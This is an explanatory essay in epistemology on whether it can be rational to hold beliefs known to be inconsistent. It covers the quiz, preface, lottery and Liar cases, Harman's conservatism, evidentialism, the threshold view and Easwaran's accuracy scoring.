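# Can it be rational to hold beliefs you know cannot all be true?

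## Three cases of beliefs that cannot all be true

A set of beliefs is inconsistent when its members cannot all be true. Philosophers have commonly assumed that a rational person who notices an inconsistency in her beliefs will give up at least one of them. Since the early 1960s, though, a number of philosophers have described fairly ordinary situations in which doing so looks like a mistake. In these situations, a person has good evidence for each of many beliefs, but she also has good evidence that at least one of them is false and cannot tell which.

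### The quiz

*What is rational belief?* (Dutant and Littlejohn, 2023) describes a quiz-taker with one hidden mistake, and Martin Smith's *Is it ever rational to hold inconsistent beliefs?* retells the case with round numbers. Anita takes a general knowledge quiz of 100 questions. She knows the topics well, answers every question confidently and believes each of her answers, such as that Sacramento is the capital of California and that the House of Lancaster fought the House of York in the Wars of the Roses. The quizmaster then tells her that exactly one of her answers is wrong, but not which one. If she believes him and still believes all her answers, she has 101 beliefs that cannot all be true.

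If Anita trusts the quizmaster, she has three options. The first is to stop believing any of her 100 answers. That would remove the inconsistency, but 99 of the answers are right, and it seems an overreaction to lose confidence in her answer about the capital of California because of a mistake that is probably in another answer.

Anita could instead drop some answers and keep the rest, if she had a way to choose. Smith points out that dropping the answers for which she has the weakest evidence can go wrong. Suppose her evidence for answers 6 and 23 is weak, but she has strong evidence that they are either both right or both wrong, perhaps because they came from the same source. Then neither is a good candidate for the single mistake, since if one were wrong, the other would be too. To choose properly, she would have to compare her evidence for all 100 answers and work out the connections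 between them. Nobody could do that on the spot, so any quick choice would in practice be arbitrary.

She could also keep believing every answer and believe the quizmaster too. Smith thinks this is plausibly the best of the three options, and at least not obviously worse than the others. Most of us can imagine doing the same.

Smith sets aside the possibility of doubting the quizmaster. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, considers it through a variant about a visitors' book. Over a year, each friend who visits writes an interesting fact in the book, and the last friend writes that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. The host was willing to take all the others at their word, so Littlejohn argues that it would be dogmatic to make an exception for the last friend. Telling the host to believe only the true entries doesn't help, because he cannot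 tell which ones they are.

### The preface and the lottery

The debate is older than the quiz. In 1964 David Makinson, then a graduate student, was reading a textbook on the foundations of mathematics by Raymond Wilder. In the preface Wilder thanked his colleagues and added that the errors in the book were not their fault, which takes it for granted that there were some. (He was right. The 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*.)

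Makinson (1965) generalized this in *The Paradox of the Preface*. An author believes each of the many claims in his new book, s₁ to sₙ. But readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, among claims he had believed just as firmly. So he also believes that at least one claim in the new book is false, which amounts to believing not-(s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ). These beliefs cannot all be true, because if every claim in the book is true, his belief that at least one is false must be wrong. Makinson commented that the author has learned from experience and is being rational, even though he knows that his beliefs are incompatible.

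We can call either a single belief or a whole collection of beliefs rational, but Makinson tentatively suggested that the preface case establishes only that each of the author's beliefs is rational taken singly. On that reading, the collection is still defective and the author ought to change it, an implication Makinson himself called "perhaps unwelcome". In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) is less guarded and counts the possibility of rational inconsistent belief among the lessons of the case.

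Smith doubts that the author should hold the preface belief. An author can be modest by writing that there *might* be errors, or that there are *likely* to be errors, and neither statement contradicts anything in the book. Writing that there *are* errors is a stronger claim. If a reviewer made it only because the book was long and ambitious, we would expect the reviewer to point to one, and the author has even better evidence for the book's contents than the reviewer does. Roger Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, goes further and argues that people who write such prefaces do not have inconsistent beliefs. These replies have some force. Mistakes in other books make a mistake in this one likely, but it is at least debatable whether they entitle the author to believe outright that there is one.

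Henry Kyburg presented the lottery case slightly earlier, at a meeting of logicians in 1959, and published it in a book in 1961. In his 1970 version, a fair lottery has 1,000,000 tickets and one prize, so ticket 1 will almost certainly lose. Kyburg argued that if high probability is ever a good enough reason to accept a statement, we should accept that ticket 1 will lose. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket, but we also accept that one ticket will win.

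Kyburg considered adding a rule that most people would accept without much thought: if it is rational to believe one thing and rational to believe another, it is rational to believe both together. Applying the rule to the beliefs about tickets 1 and 2, then adding ticket 3, and so on, makes it rational to believe that no ticket will win. Applying it once more, to this belief and the belief that some ticket will win, makes it rational to believe a contradiction. Kyburg kept the beliefs about the tickets and rejected the rule, calling the habit of insisting on it "conjunctivitis".

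### How the cases differ

Each of the three cases consists of many beliefs and one further belief which implies that they are not all true. If the many beliefs concern separate matters, removing any one belief from the set, including the further one, leaves beliefs that could all be true together. The evidence of error differs in each case, so the cases are not interchangeable.

Anita's evidence is a report from someone who has marked her answers. The author is generalising from mistakes in earlier books, since nobody has found one in the new book. In the lottery, the evidence is the rules, which guarantee a winner.

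The rules of the lottery are also the only reason anyone has for thinking that ticket 7 will lose. By contrast, Anita learned about Sacramento long before she met the quizmaster, and the author has researched each of his claims. Dutant and Littlejohn quote the philosopher Richard Foley's remark that an author can know the claims in a book to be true, whereas nobody knows, before hearing the result, that a particular ticket has lost. Smith disagrees with Dutant and Littlejohn about the quiz but agrees that it is not rational to believe outright that a given ticket will lose. So one could dismiss the lottery case on the ground that the beliefs in it were never good ones, but that would not resolve the quiz case.

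The three cases also differ in how the inconsistency can be resolved. Anita can ask the quizmaster which answer was wrong, or look the answers up. The author can keep rechecking the book, though each check takes more time and finds fewer mistakes. If he instead cuts claims to avoid error, Makinson notes, he will end up with a very slim book. The ticket-holder has nothing to check, but he can suspend judgement about every ticket until the draw.

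The quiz is therefore the most troublesome of the three cases for someone who thinks that rational beliefs must be consistent. There is good evidence both for the answers and for a mistake among them, and none of it depends on a theory about how probable a claim must be before it is rational to believe it.

### The Liar

Large numbers seem to matter in these examples. Makinson observes that the lottery example would be much less convincing with a dozen tickets. But people can also have a small set of beliefs that they know to be inconsistent, as happens whenever they cannot solve a paradox.

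The best-known such argument is the Liar, which philosophers have discussed since antiquity. It can be stated using the sentence "This sentence is not true." If the sentence is true, then things are as it describes them, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are again as it describes them, so it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) opens by stating that its own first sentence is a lie, and the same reasoning applies to that statement.

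The argument needs only elementary logic and the assumptions that the sentence is meaningful and that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes them. Each of these looks true. The familiar suggestion that some sentences are neither true nor false does not obviously help, because a sentence that is neither is still not true.

In the Liar paradox, the evidence of error is a piece of reasoning, rather than a quizmaster's report or a history of similar mistakes. The possible sources of error differ too. Anita has no reason to question the logic that connects "exactly one answer is wrong" with "the answers are not all right", but someone puzzled by the Liar may wonder whether the fault lies in a premise or in one of the steps. Most people have no idea how to settle this, and in *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) uses paradoxical arguments of this kind as examples of inconsistencies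 that ordinary people should put up with.

### Belief, credence, evidence and consistency

Belief in all these cases is all-or-nothing. Anita either takes it to be true that Sacramento is the capital of California or she does not. A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). It is often hard to tell the two apart from behaviour. Someone who carries an umbrella may believe that it is raining, or may only think that it might be. Littlejohn suggests looking at emotions instead. A visitor can *fear* that the dog is in the yard while thinking it only possible, but a visitor who is *upset* that the dog is in the yard believes that it is there.

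The distinction matters because high credences do not create the same problem. Frank Ramsey noticed this in a short manuscript of 1929, which Makinson quotes. We cannot assert a list of things and add that one of them is false without contradicting ourselves, but we can be nearly certain of each item and also nearly certain that one of them is false. A person who had only credences, and no beliefs, would escape the difficulty. She would also have to stop taking almost anything about the world to be simply true, and Kyburg thought that was too much to give up. Credences can have a different fault, which is that they are *incoherent* when they break the laws of probability.

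*Evidence* is whatever a person has to go on in judging whether something is true. It includes what she sees and remembers, what other people tell her, and what she works out. Evidence can mislead, so Anita may have had as much of it for her one wrong answer as for the others.

*Consistency* is a property of sets of beliefs. Anita's 101 beliefs are inconsistent because they cannot all be true together, although each could be true individually. Consistency is also a fairly weak requirement, since every belief in a consistent set can be false.

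### Four questions about inconsistency

The question "Can it be rational to have inconsistent beliefs?" could mean at least four things.

The question could be about inconsistencies that nobody has noticed. A woman believes that her dental appointment is on Tuesday the 4th and that the month began on a Monday, but she has never put the two together and realized that the 4th must be a Thursday. It would be harsh to call her irrational, and even some firm opponents of inconsistency would not. Sharon Ryan's dissertation, *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), argues that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements, but not one she *knows* to be inconsistent.

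The question could be about inconsistencies that the believer has noticed. The woman with the appointment can resolve hers by looking at a calendar. Anita has noticed that her beliefs are inconsistent but cannot resolve the inconsistency as easily, at least until she can reach the quizmaster.

The question could be about believing something and also its negation, for example believing both that the appointment is on Tuesday and that it is not. Anita is not in this state, because none of her 101 beliefs is the negation of any other.

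The question could also be about believing a single contradiction, a proposition of the form "p and not-p". This is what most people have in mind when they call inconsistency absurd, but the author in the preface paradox need not believe one. As the logician Graham Priest (1998) points out, the author believes each claim and also believes that the claims are not all true, but does not believe the contradiction that follows. To reach it, he would have to join his claims into one long claim, and then join that claim to its negation, which he already believes. Kyburg held that believing the contradiction is irrational, but that holding the inconsistent set of beliefs can be rational.

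In at least one borderline case, a person whose beliefs conflict with each other also believes a single contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a logic student who must pick out 100 truths from a list on which every item is either a truth of logic or a contradiction. He believes each of his answers but, being modest, also believes that at least one of them is false. If he has made a mistake, he believes a contradiction, because the only falsehoods on the list are contradictions. If he has made no mistake, all his answers are truths of logic, so his belief that at least one is false is itself a contradiction. Either way he believes a contradiction, though he could not say which of his beliefs it is.

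Philosophers disagree about what a person should do when she notices that her beliefs are inconsistent. Harman holds that if she sees no good way to repair them, she may sometimes keep them while trying to prevent the contradiction from spreading. Evidentialists, who hold that a person's evidence fixes what she is justified in believing, can say that she should judge each belief by the evidence for it, even when the resulting set is inconsistent. Defenders of consistency reply that the propositions a person is justified in believing always form a consistent set, so Anita must have lost her justification for at least one of her 101 beliefs. Others think that being consistent and following the evidence are separate demands, and that a person in a case like Anita's cannot meet both.

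## Harman's argument for keeping beliefs known to be inconsistent

The Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman came to the subject of inconsistent beliefs through the more general question of what logic has to do with reasoning. He raised that question in *Logic and Reasoning* and developed his answer in a book, *Change in View* (1986). He concluded that logic has less to do with reasoning than philosophers tend to suppose, and that "avoid inconsistency" is a good rule with exceptions.

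### Logic and changing one's mind

Logic is about which propositions follow from which. Modus ponens, for example, is the principle that "if p then q" and "p" together imply "q". It holds without exception, and it is not about anyone's beliefs. Reasoning, as Harman uses the word, is how people revise their beliefs, giving up old ones as well as adding new ones.

Cadenas (2017), in *Issues in the Normativity of Logic and the Logic as Model View*, illustrates the difference with Mary, who believes that if she looks in the cupboard, she will see Cheerios. She looks, and there are none. Her beliefs about the cupboard and about where she is looking imply that she is seeing Cheerios, but she should change her mind about what is in the cupboard rather than conclude that she is seeing them. Logic can help her see that she has to give up one of her beliefs, but she needs more than logic to decide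 which one.

In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, Harman (2011) restates the point and extends it to probability theory and decision theory. These theories define consistency, but a principle about what to do on finding an inconsistency is an addition to them and needs its own argument. Harman accepts such a principle with the qualification "other things being equal". He thinks something similar is true of other sciences. Someone who knows that the laws of chemistry prevent her beliefs from all being true has the same kind of reason to revise them.

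William Max Knorpp (1997), in *The Relevance of Logic to Reasoning and Belief Revision*, rejects both parts of this view. He argues that reasoning is not always a matter of revising beliefs, and that logic is of the utmost relevance to both reasoning and belief revision. The first claim is somewhat plausible. A lawyer can work out what would follow from a witness's story without believing any of it. Harman could reply that she still forms a new belief about what the story implies, but it would be odd to say she had changed her view of the case.

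Knorpp's second claim may conflict with Harman's position less than it appears to. Cadenas points out that Harman denies only that logic is *specially* relevant to reasoning, so it could still be very relevant. In a 1984 paper, Harman even admitted to feeling, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have some special role, and he spent most of the paper on a theory that would give it one. The theory failed partly because "she knows that it is raining, so it is raining" is as obvious as any step in logic, although "knows" is not a logical word.

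Feldman (1989), reviewing *Change in View*, found a gap in Harman's case against the more modest rule that people should believe the obvious consequences of their beliefs. Harman had objected that a chain of obvious steps can lead to any consequence, however remote, so the rule would require people to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Feldman replies that the rule applies only to what a person actually believes. If P obviously implies Q, and Q obviously implies R, someone who believes P should believe Q. But until she believes Q, the rule does not require her to believe R. This seems right, although the rule would still require her to believe many obvious and useless things.

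Even if Knorpp is right about the importance of logic, the rule "avoid inconsistency" could still have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes eighteen ways of connecting what follows from what with rules about belief. In some, logic settles what a person ought to believe, and in others it gives her only a reason, which other reasons can outweigh. Harman needs to show that the reason to avoid inconsistency is sometimes outweighed.

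### Beliefs in a finite mind

Harman's exceptions depend on his view of how people store beliefs. Someone has an *explicit belief* when she has a mental representation with that content. Harman treats an explicit belief as a real state of the person that can lead her to act or form other beliefs. She believes something *implicitly* when it is easy to infer from her explicit beliefs. For example, most people have never stored the fact that 104 + 3 = 107, but in a sense they believed it all along.

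On Harman's view, a representation is either in someone's memory or not, so explicit belief is all-or-nothing. *Change in View* still allows that people hold some explicit beliefs more strongly than others. Implicit belief comes in degrees, because some things are easier to infer than others.

Harman's principles of reasoning apply to explicit beliefs, which take up space in the mind. Someone who believes that she is wearing blue socks could infer that she is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, and infinitely many similar things. Harman's principle of *clutter avoidance* is that people should not fill their minds with trivialities. A related principle is that a person should add a belief only if she is interested in whether it is true.

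The definition of implicit belief creates a difficulty in the quiz case. Anita's 100 answers rather obviously imply that she got everything right. If she implicitly believes whatever her explicit beliefs obviously imply, then she implicitly believes that all her answers are right, while explicitly believing that one of them is wrong. She would then believe both a claim and its negation, which is much harder to defend than an inconsistency spread over 101 beliefs. Harman could amend the definition so that nobody implicitly believes what she explicitly rejects, which seems sensible.

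Harman also needs to explain why people should have all-or-nothing beliefs, since someone with only credences would avoid the problem. He answers that people would need too many credences to manage. Ten unrelated propositions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of true and false, and 100 propositions have 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰. A person who reasoned only by probabilities would need a credence for each combination, or some shortcut for calculating it, and would have to update them all whenever she learned something. Harman thinks that finite creatures can do this only in very special cases.

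The quiz may be one of those cases. Once Anita knows that exactly one answer is wrong, only 100 combinations are left, one for each answer that could be the mistake. If she has no idea which it is, she can give each answer a credence of 0.99. So Harman's argument gives people a reason not to replace all their beliefs with credences, but Anita can still use credences for the quiz.

### Conservatism and coherence

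According to Harman, a person revising her beliefs must balance two considerations. *Conservatism* means not changing one's view without a positive reason, and changing it as little as possible when there is one. *Coherence* means having beliefs that fit together, largely by explaining one another. (Harman's "incoherent" thus covers more than credences that break the laws of probability.) He regards inconsistency as an extreme form of incoherence, so coherence gives people a reason to remove it. But removing every inconsistency might mean giving up too many other beliefs, in which case conservatism can outweigh that reason.

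In *Change in View*, Harman measures the size of a change by counting the explicit beliefs added and dropped. By this measure, Anita would make a large change if she gave up all 100 answers. Awkwardly, she could also restore consistency by giving up just one answer, chosen at random, and it is hard to see how a change could be much smaller.

Other parts of Harman's theory count against this easy repair. In his 2011 paper he says that people can choose arbitrarily when deciding what to do, but should not when deciding what to believe. If two routes are equally good, Mary can simply pick one, but Bob, who knows only that she will take one of them, can't simply pick which one to believe she is taking. Choosing at random which answer to drop looks like the mistake Bob would make if he did. It would also leave Anita with strange beliefs. If she drops her answer about Sacramento but still believes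 the other 99 answers and the quizmaster, her remaining beliefs are consistent, but they imply that Sacramento is not the capital of California, which she has no reason at all to think.

Harman doesn't discuss the quiz, so this is only an application of his principles. If it is right, it is reasonable for Anita to keep all her answers because she has no grounds for choosing among the small repairs available to her, not because of the size of the change.

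### When there is no time to find the mistake

Harman's first exception to "avoid inconsistency" is for someone who discovers that her beliefs are inconsistent and sees no easy way to fix them. She may not have the time or ability to work out the best response. Harman thinks she should then, at least sometimes, keep the beliefs and try to stop the contradiction from affecting the rest of her thinking. *Change in View* gives the Liar paradox as an example, along with everyday cases in which people are too busy to deal with an inconsistency they have found.

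The philosopher of logic Hartry Field makes a similar point in *Why You Don't Need Brain Surgery to Change Logic*, an interview with 3:16 AM. He says that keeping a known inconsistency is often the most rational response for someone who isn't sure how best to remove it, and that being able to manage such tensions is an important part of being rational.

It is less clear that this exception justifies the beliefs themselves. Suppose a bookkeeper finds at five o'clock that two totals that should match differ by £40. She can reasonably go home and look for the mistake in the morning, but it doesn't follow that she is justified in believing both totals overnight. She could suspend judgement about both without knowing where the mistake is. Since this takes no time, lack of time doesn't seem to excuse her for continuing to believe them.

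Harman's 2011 version of the point is open to the same reply. He says it isn't normally rational to spend much effort checking one's beliefs for consistency, since the task is computationally intractable. He adds that it is not always intelligent to drop everything else to work out how to remove an inconsistency one has discovered. Both claims are hard to deny, but they are about how people should spend their time, and someone who thinks rational beliefs must be consistent could accept them.

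The Liar is a better example for Harman than the bookkeeper's totals, because suspending judgement in that case would interfere with other reasoning. People rely on the principle about truth behind the paradox whenever they hear that what somebody said is true and draw a conclusion about the world. They rely on elementary logic even more. Someone who suspended judgement about both until she had solved the Liar would be unable to think about much else.

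But she might not have to go that far. She could believe that the principle about truth holds for ordinary sentences, and leave open whether it holds for peculiar ones such as the Liar. This would remove the inconsistency without solving the paradox, since she would not need to know exactly which sentences the principle fails for. Harman himself favours a solution on which it fails for some. If people can usually limit their beliefs in this way, the first exception shows only that they may put off finding a proper solution. There may be inconsistencies that can't be removed like this, but Harman would need an example of one.

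### The belief that some of one's beliefs are false

Harman's second exception would remain even with more time. He argues that a rational person who knows she is fallible ought to believe that at least one of her beliefs is false. As in the preface case, her beliefs then cannot all be true. The later *Change in View* makes a weaker claim, that someone might well be *justified* in believing this while continuing to hold each of her other beliefs. Rationality may then only permit the inconsistency, rather than require it as in the earlier version.

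The philosopher John Williams finds Harman's example more convincing than the preface case because it does not need a book. An author can hardly think about the conjunction of every statement in a long book, so Williams doubts that anyone could believe its negation, as Makinson's author is supposed to. It is much easier to believe "some of my beliefs are false". The evidence for it is also better. Authors may have only a few earlier books to go by, but anyone who recalls what she believed ten or twenty years ago will find mistakes, and there is no reason to suppose that she has stopped making them.

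The doubt about the preface belief arises here too, since perhaps she should believe only that she is *very likely* to have a false belief. Williams replies that good inductive evidence supports the conclusion itself, not merely the claim that it is probable. If someone is afraid that all the oxygen in the room will suddenly collect in one corner, he says, it would be right to tell him "That won't happen", and a bit odd to say only that it is very unlikely. But the same reasoning may also support believing that a given ticket in a large enough lottery will lose, because its chance of winning is just as small, and many philosophers deny that anyone should believe this outright.

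Doris Olin is the most persistent critic of such cases. She considers an argument that infers from errors in someone's past beliefs that a particular list of their present beliefs contains an error. To reach that conclusion, the person would have to know what is on the list, and hardly anyone could list all their beliefs. Williams answers that the person can believe there is a mistake somewhere among their beliefs without knowing what they all are, and that their beliefs will still be inconsistent.

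Olin also questions the induction, because a method of forming beliefs can be imperfect without there being a reliable connection between using it and being wrong. Williams agrees but says the argument needs much less. Memory and perception are mostly reliable, yet very large collections of beliefs formed from them have regularly included at least one mistake, so it is reasonable to expect the same of the present collection.

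Her most serious objection is that a person in this position would be justified in believing two things that directly contradict each other. Suppose that the rule Kyburg rejected holds for justified beliefs, and that a person is also justified in believing whatever she can see follows from them together. Take one of her ordinary beliefs, such as that she owns a bicycle. If she is justified in each of her other beliefs, she is justified in believing all of them together. But these include the belief that she is wrong about something, so together they imply that she does not own a bicycle, and she would be justified in believing that as well.

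Williams replies that nobody could carry out this reasoning. To see what follows from their beliefs, a person would have to identify nearly all of them, including unconscious ones and fleeting perceptions, and then think of them all at once.

This is a reasonable defence of the general belief in one's own fallibility, but it does not help much with smaller sets of beliefs. Williams describes a person who has memorized the capitals of 196 countries and knows that she has often found at least one error when checking her list. She can go through all 196 and see what they imply. Williams accepts that Olin's objection applies to this case unless one of the principles behind it is false. The same is true of the quiz, which has only 100 answers. The defence also makes the second exception depend on human limitations after all, because a being who could survey all its beliefs would face the objection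 in full.

The belief "at least one of my beliefs is false" raises a further problem if it applies to itself. If it were false, all the person's beliefs would be true, including this one, which is impossible. So it must be true, and one of her *other* beliefs must be false. This is strange, because it seems that nobody could guarantee a mistake about geography or bicycles just by adopting a modest opinion. Williams defends this version only tentatively. The version he prefers, "at least one of my *other* beliefs is false", is safer because it avoids this problem and still makes the whole set inconsistent.

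### How far Harman's argument is about evidence

The claim that evidence can make inconsistent beliefs rational is at most half of Harman's view. The first exception is about people's limited time and ability, and what they would lose by giving up beliefs. Evidence matters more to the second exception, since people learn that they are fallible by discovering their mistakes. But Harman explains why it can be rational to keep inconsistent beliefs by appealing to conservatism, not by saying that the evidence for each belief is still good.

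These explanations can apply to different beliefs, because conservatism allows a person to keep beliefs for which they no longer have any evidence. Harman points out that people usually forget why they came to believe something, and that keeping track of their reasons would clutter their minds. He therefore thinks they should give up a belief only if they positively believe their reasons for it were no good.

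Feldman gives two examples against this. He had forgotten how he first learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was generally right about prominent politicians and that nobody had recently corrected him. He still had that evidence, so he didn't need conservatism to justify the belief. But suppose he believes that it will be sunny for his family's picnic next Sunday, with no forecast and no reason to trust himself about the weather. Feldman thinks this belief is unjustified, even if he has never concluded that his reasons for it were bad. Both verdicts seem right, and evidence explains them better than conservatism does.

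Feldman also complains that Harman never makes clear what goal his "ought" serves. If a boss rewards employees for having many trivial beliefs, they ought, in a sense, to acquire some, whether or not those beliefs are likely to be true. In a later paper on the practical side of deciding what to believe, Harman says conservatism can have a practical justification. That partly answers Feldman's question, but it makes conservatism less useful to anyone who wants to show that Anita's evidence justifies her beliefs.

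Harman also doesn't think that strong evidence is always enough for belief. In *Thought*, Harman (1973) considers a rule that people may believe something if and only if its probability is greater than 0.99. He objects that the rule would permit the inconsistent beliefs in the lottery case, and that we don't ordinarily think people have these beliefs, however confident they are that each participant will lose.

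In *Change in View*, Harman is less sure about the lottery. If Mary is justified in believing that her ticket will lose, it is hard to see how she could have been justified in buying it. But her ticket is more likely to lose than many newspaper stories are to be true, and we ordinarily say that people can learn things from newspapers.

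## The evidentialist case for judging each belief separately

Harman's conservatism lets a person keep a belief partly because she already has it. Feldman's complaints about this come from a rival view, evidentialism, on which only evidence can justify a belief. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) define it as the view that an attitude towards a proposition (belief, disbelief or suspended judgement) is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence she has then. Someone who looks at a lawn in broad daylight is justified in believing there is something green in front of her, and someone who has tasted sugar is justified in disbelieving that it is sour. Everyone should suspend judgement about whether the number of ducks in the world is even, since our evidence makes odd and even equally likely.

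Human limits don't affect what is justified in this sense. Feldman and Conee compare justification to the standard a teacher sets for an A, which most of the class may be unable to meet. So an evidentialist can't defend Anita by pointing out that she has no time to find her mistake. If she is justified in believing both the quizmaster and all her answers, that must be because each belief fits her evidence.

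The definition covers one attitude to one proposition and doesn't mention consistency. But we can judge Anita's beliefs separately and still take into account what she has learned about the whole set. The quizmaster's report is evidence about her answer on Sacramento, because it affects how likely that answer is to be right. Feldman and Conee's definition of a *well-founded* belief allows for this. A person must hold the belief on the basis of evidence that it fits, and no larger body of her evidence may count against it.

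Evidentialism alone doesn't settle whether Anita's 101 beliefs can all be justified, because Feldman and Conee leave open what makes an attitude "fit" the evidence. On Martin Smith's account, for example, evidence never supports every member of an inconsistent set, so an evidentialist who accepted this account would have to side with the defenders of consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* gives a more common account, on which evidence supports a proposition only if it makes it more likely to be true than not. If support depends on probability in this way, inconsistent beliefs can all be justified.

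### The threshold view

According to the *threshold view*, it is rational to believe a proposition when its probability on one's evidence is high enough. Richard Foley calls this the Lockean thesis because he finds hints of it in John Locke's discussion of degrees of assent. He accepts that even an ideally logical person, whose credences obey the laws of probability, could rationally have inconsistent beliefs. David Christensen reaches a similar position by asking what logic is for. According to a review of his book *Putting Logic in its Place* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he thinks that logic constrains people's credences rather than their all-or-nothing beliefs. For instance, if one of Anita's answers is about Sacramento, she can't reasonably be more confident that all her answers are right than that this one is.

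Suppose an author makes 300 claims, each with a probability of 0.99, and the claims are independent, so the truth of some has no bearing on the truth of the others. The probability that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the probability of at least one error is about 0.951. If the threshold for belief is 0.95, the author can rationally believe every claim and also believe that at least one of them is false, although these 301 beliefs cannot all be true.

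If the book had 298 claims, the probability of an error would be just under 0.95, so the author should not believe that there is one. It seems silly for two claims to matter so much, but any sharp threshold will have this effect somewhere, and a defender of the view can say that "high enough" is vague.

The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose the author copied all his claims from a single source that has a 0.99 chance of being entirely right and is otherwise entirely wrong. Each claim still has a probability of 0.99, but so does the claim that the whole book is correct, so he should not believe that it contains an error. At the other extreme, exactly one of Anita's answers is certain to be wrong, yet each can have a probability of 0.99. Easwaran (2015) notes in *Dr. Truthlove* that if 100 claims each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true can be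 anything from 0 to 0.99. Real books fall in between, so the errors in an author's earlier books are probably a better guide to whether a new one contains errors than multiplying the probabilities of its claims.

The lottery case requires no such assumption. In Kyburg's lottery, each ticket has a probability of 0.999999 of losing, so on the threshold view it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also to believe that one will win. The view also explains Makinson's remark that a lottery with only a dozen tickets would be less convincing. Each ticket would then have a probability of only about 0.917 of losing, which is below a threshold of 0.95.

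A high probability may not be enough to justify a belief, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alvin Goldman's example of a detective whose facts make it overwhelmingly likely that Jones committed a crime, but the statistical argument that shows this is too complex for the detective to follow. He doesn't seem justified in believing that Jones did it. Nobody sees everything that follows from what they know, so perhaps a person must also grasp how her evidence supports a conclusion. Anita would meet this requirement, because she can easily see why each of her answers is likely to be right.

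### How large an inconsistent set has to be

The threshold view allows some inconsistent sets of beliefs, but only if they are large enough. Suppose n propositions cannot all be true, and each has a probability greater than t. Then each has a probability of less than 1 − t of being false. The probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of these probabilities, so it is less than n(1 − t). But it is certain that at least one is false, so this probability is 1. Therefore n(1 − t) > 1, so n > 1/(1 − t).

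An inconsistent set must therefore have at least 21 members before a person can rationally believe them all at a threshold of 0.95, and at least 101 at a threshold of 0.99. Anita's answers, at exactly 0.99 each, would not exceed the second threshold. A proposition and its negation form an inconsistent set of two, so they can't both have a probability above one half.

This result applies to the bookkeeper whose two totals didn't match. She wants to believe that the first total is right, that the second is right, and that correct totals would match. Since her totals differ, these three claims cannot all be true, so at least one of them has a probability of two-thirds or less. Her evidence therefore can't justify believing all three overnight, unless the threshold for justified belief is very low.

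The threshold view offers little support for keeping all the assumptions and steps that lead to the Liar paradox, Harman's best example of an inconsistency that people should tolerate. The paradox needs only a few of them. If there are ten, they cannot all have a probability above 0.9, however obvious each one seems. But this reasoning takes elementary logic for granted, which someone puzzled by the Liar may be unwilling to do.

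The size of a set also affects how much a person should change her mind on learning that its members are not all true. Take three independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9. The probability that all three are true is 0.9³, or 0.729, so the probability that at least one is false is 0.271. The probability that the first is true but at least one of the others is false is 0.9 − 0.729, or 0.171. If someone learns that the claims are not all true, the probability of each one falls to 0.171/0.271, or about 0.63. It would then be reasonable to stop believing any of them.

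With 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the same calculation gives (0.99 − 0.366)/(1 − 0.366), or about 0.984. Learning that at least one of them is false barely lowers the probability of any particular claim.

Dutant and Littlejohn describe two cases that fit these figures well. Binh has answered a question about bears and Charis has answered one about cheetahs. They are equally good at quizzes, and they learn that exactly one of them didn't know the answer. Both should suspend judgement. But if each had answered 200 questions and they learned that each had made a mistake or two, they could go on believing their answers.

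### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

Easwaran tries to explain two things that the arithmetic doesn't: why there should be a threshold for belief at all, and why it should be in one place rather than another. He starts from the value of being right. His Dr. Truthlove, who has just written a book with a modest preface, loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. She gains R points for each true belief, loses W points for each false one, and gets zero for any proposition she has no belief about. Her total score is the sum of these points.

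If a true belief scores R and a false one loses W, believing a proposition with probability P scores R × P − W × (1 − P) on average. This is positive when P is greater than W/(R + W), so that is the threshold for belief. With R = 1 and W = 9, the threshold is 0.9. Someone who minds mistakes more will have a higher threshold. Easwaran traces this idea to William James, who thought that people differ by temperament in how they weigh gaining truths against avoiding errors.

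We can use these values to compare Anita's options, leaving out her belief about the quizmaster because it would add the same amount to each.

| What Anita does | Score if she drops the mistake | Score if she keeps it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 100 answers | – | 90 | 90 |
| Drops one at random | 99 | 89 | 89.1 |
| Drops ten at random | 90 | 80 | 81 |
| Drops all 100 | 0 | – | 0 |

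If she keeps every answer, she has 99 true beliefs and one false one, so she scores 99 − 9 = 90 for certain. If she drops ten at random, there is a nine in ten chance that the mistake is among the 90 she keeps. Even if she drops the mistake, she only scores 90, the same as if she had kept everything. Suspending judgement about everything is far worse, and would be best only for someone who minded a false belief more than 99 times as much as she valued a true one.

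These averages rely on probabilities, but Easwaran also has an argument for people who doubt that credences exist. One set of beliefs *dominates* another if it scores at least as well however things turn out, and better in at least one case. It would be irrational to have a set of beliefs that another dominates. Easwaran shows that nothing dominates a set if its members are exactly the propositions above the threshold on some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible situation some chance. A set that dominated it would have a higher average score on those probabilities, and no set does. The probabilities here are only a device for the proof, and the person doesn't need to have them in her head. (Easwaran calls a set that nothing dominates "coherent", which is a wider use of the word than the one about credences.)

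The same scoring system rules out believing both a proposition and its negation when W is greater than R. Exactly one of the two is true, so someone who believes both gains R for the true belief and loses W for the false one. The total, R − W, is less than zero, the score for believing neither. With R = 1 and W = 9, believing both scores −8 whichever one is true.

Anita's answers differ from such a pair only in having more true beliefs to offset the false one. If a coin is under one of three cups, someone who believes of each cup that the coin is not under it has two true beliefs and one false one, and scores 2R − W. Holding all three beliefs is worthwhile only if W is less than 2R, so someone with W = 9 should suspend judgement. Anita's answers score 99R − W, which is positive for almost anyone's values of R and W.

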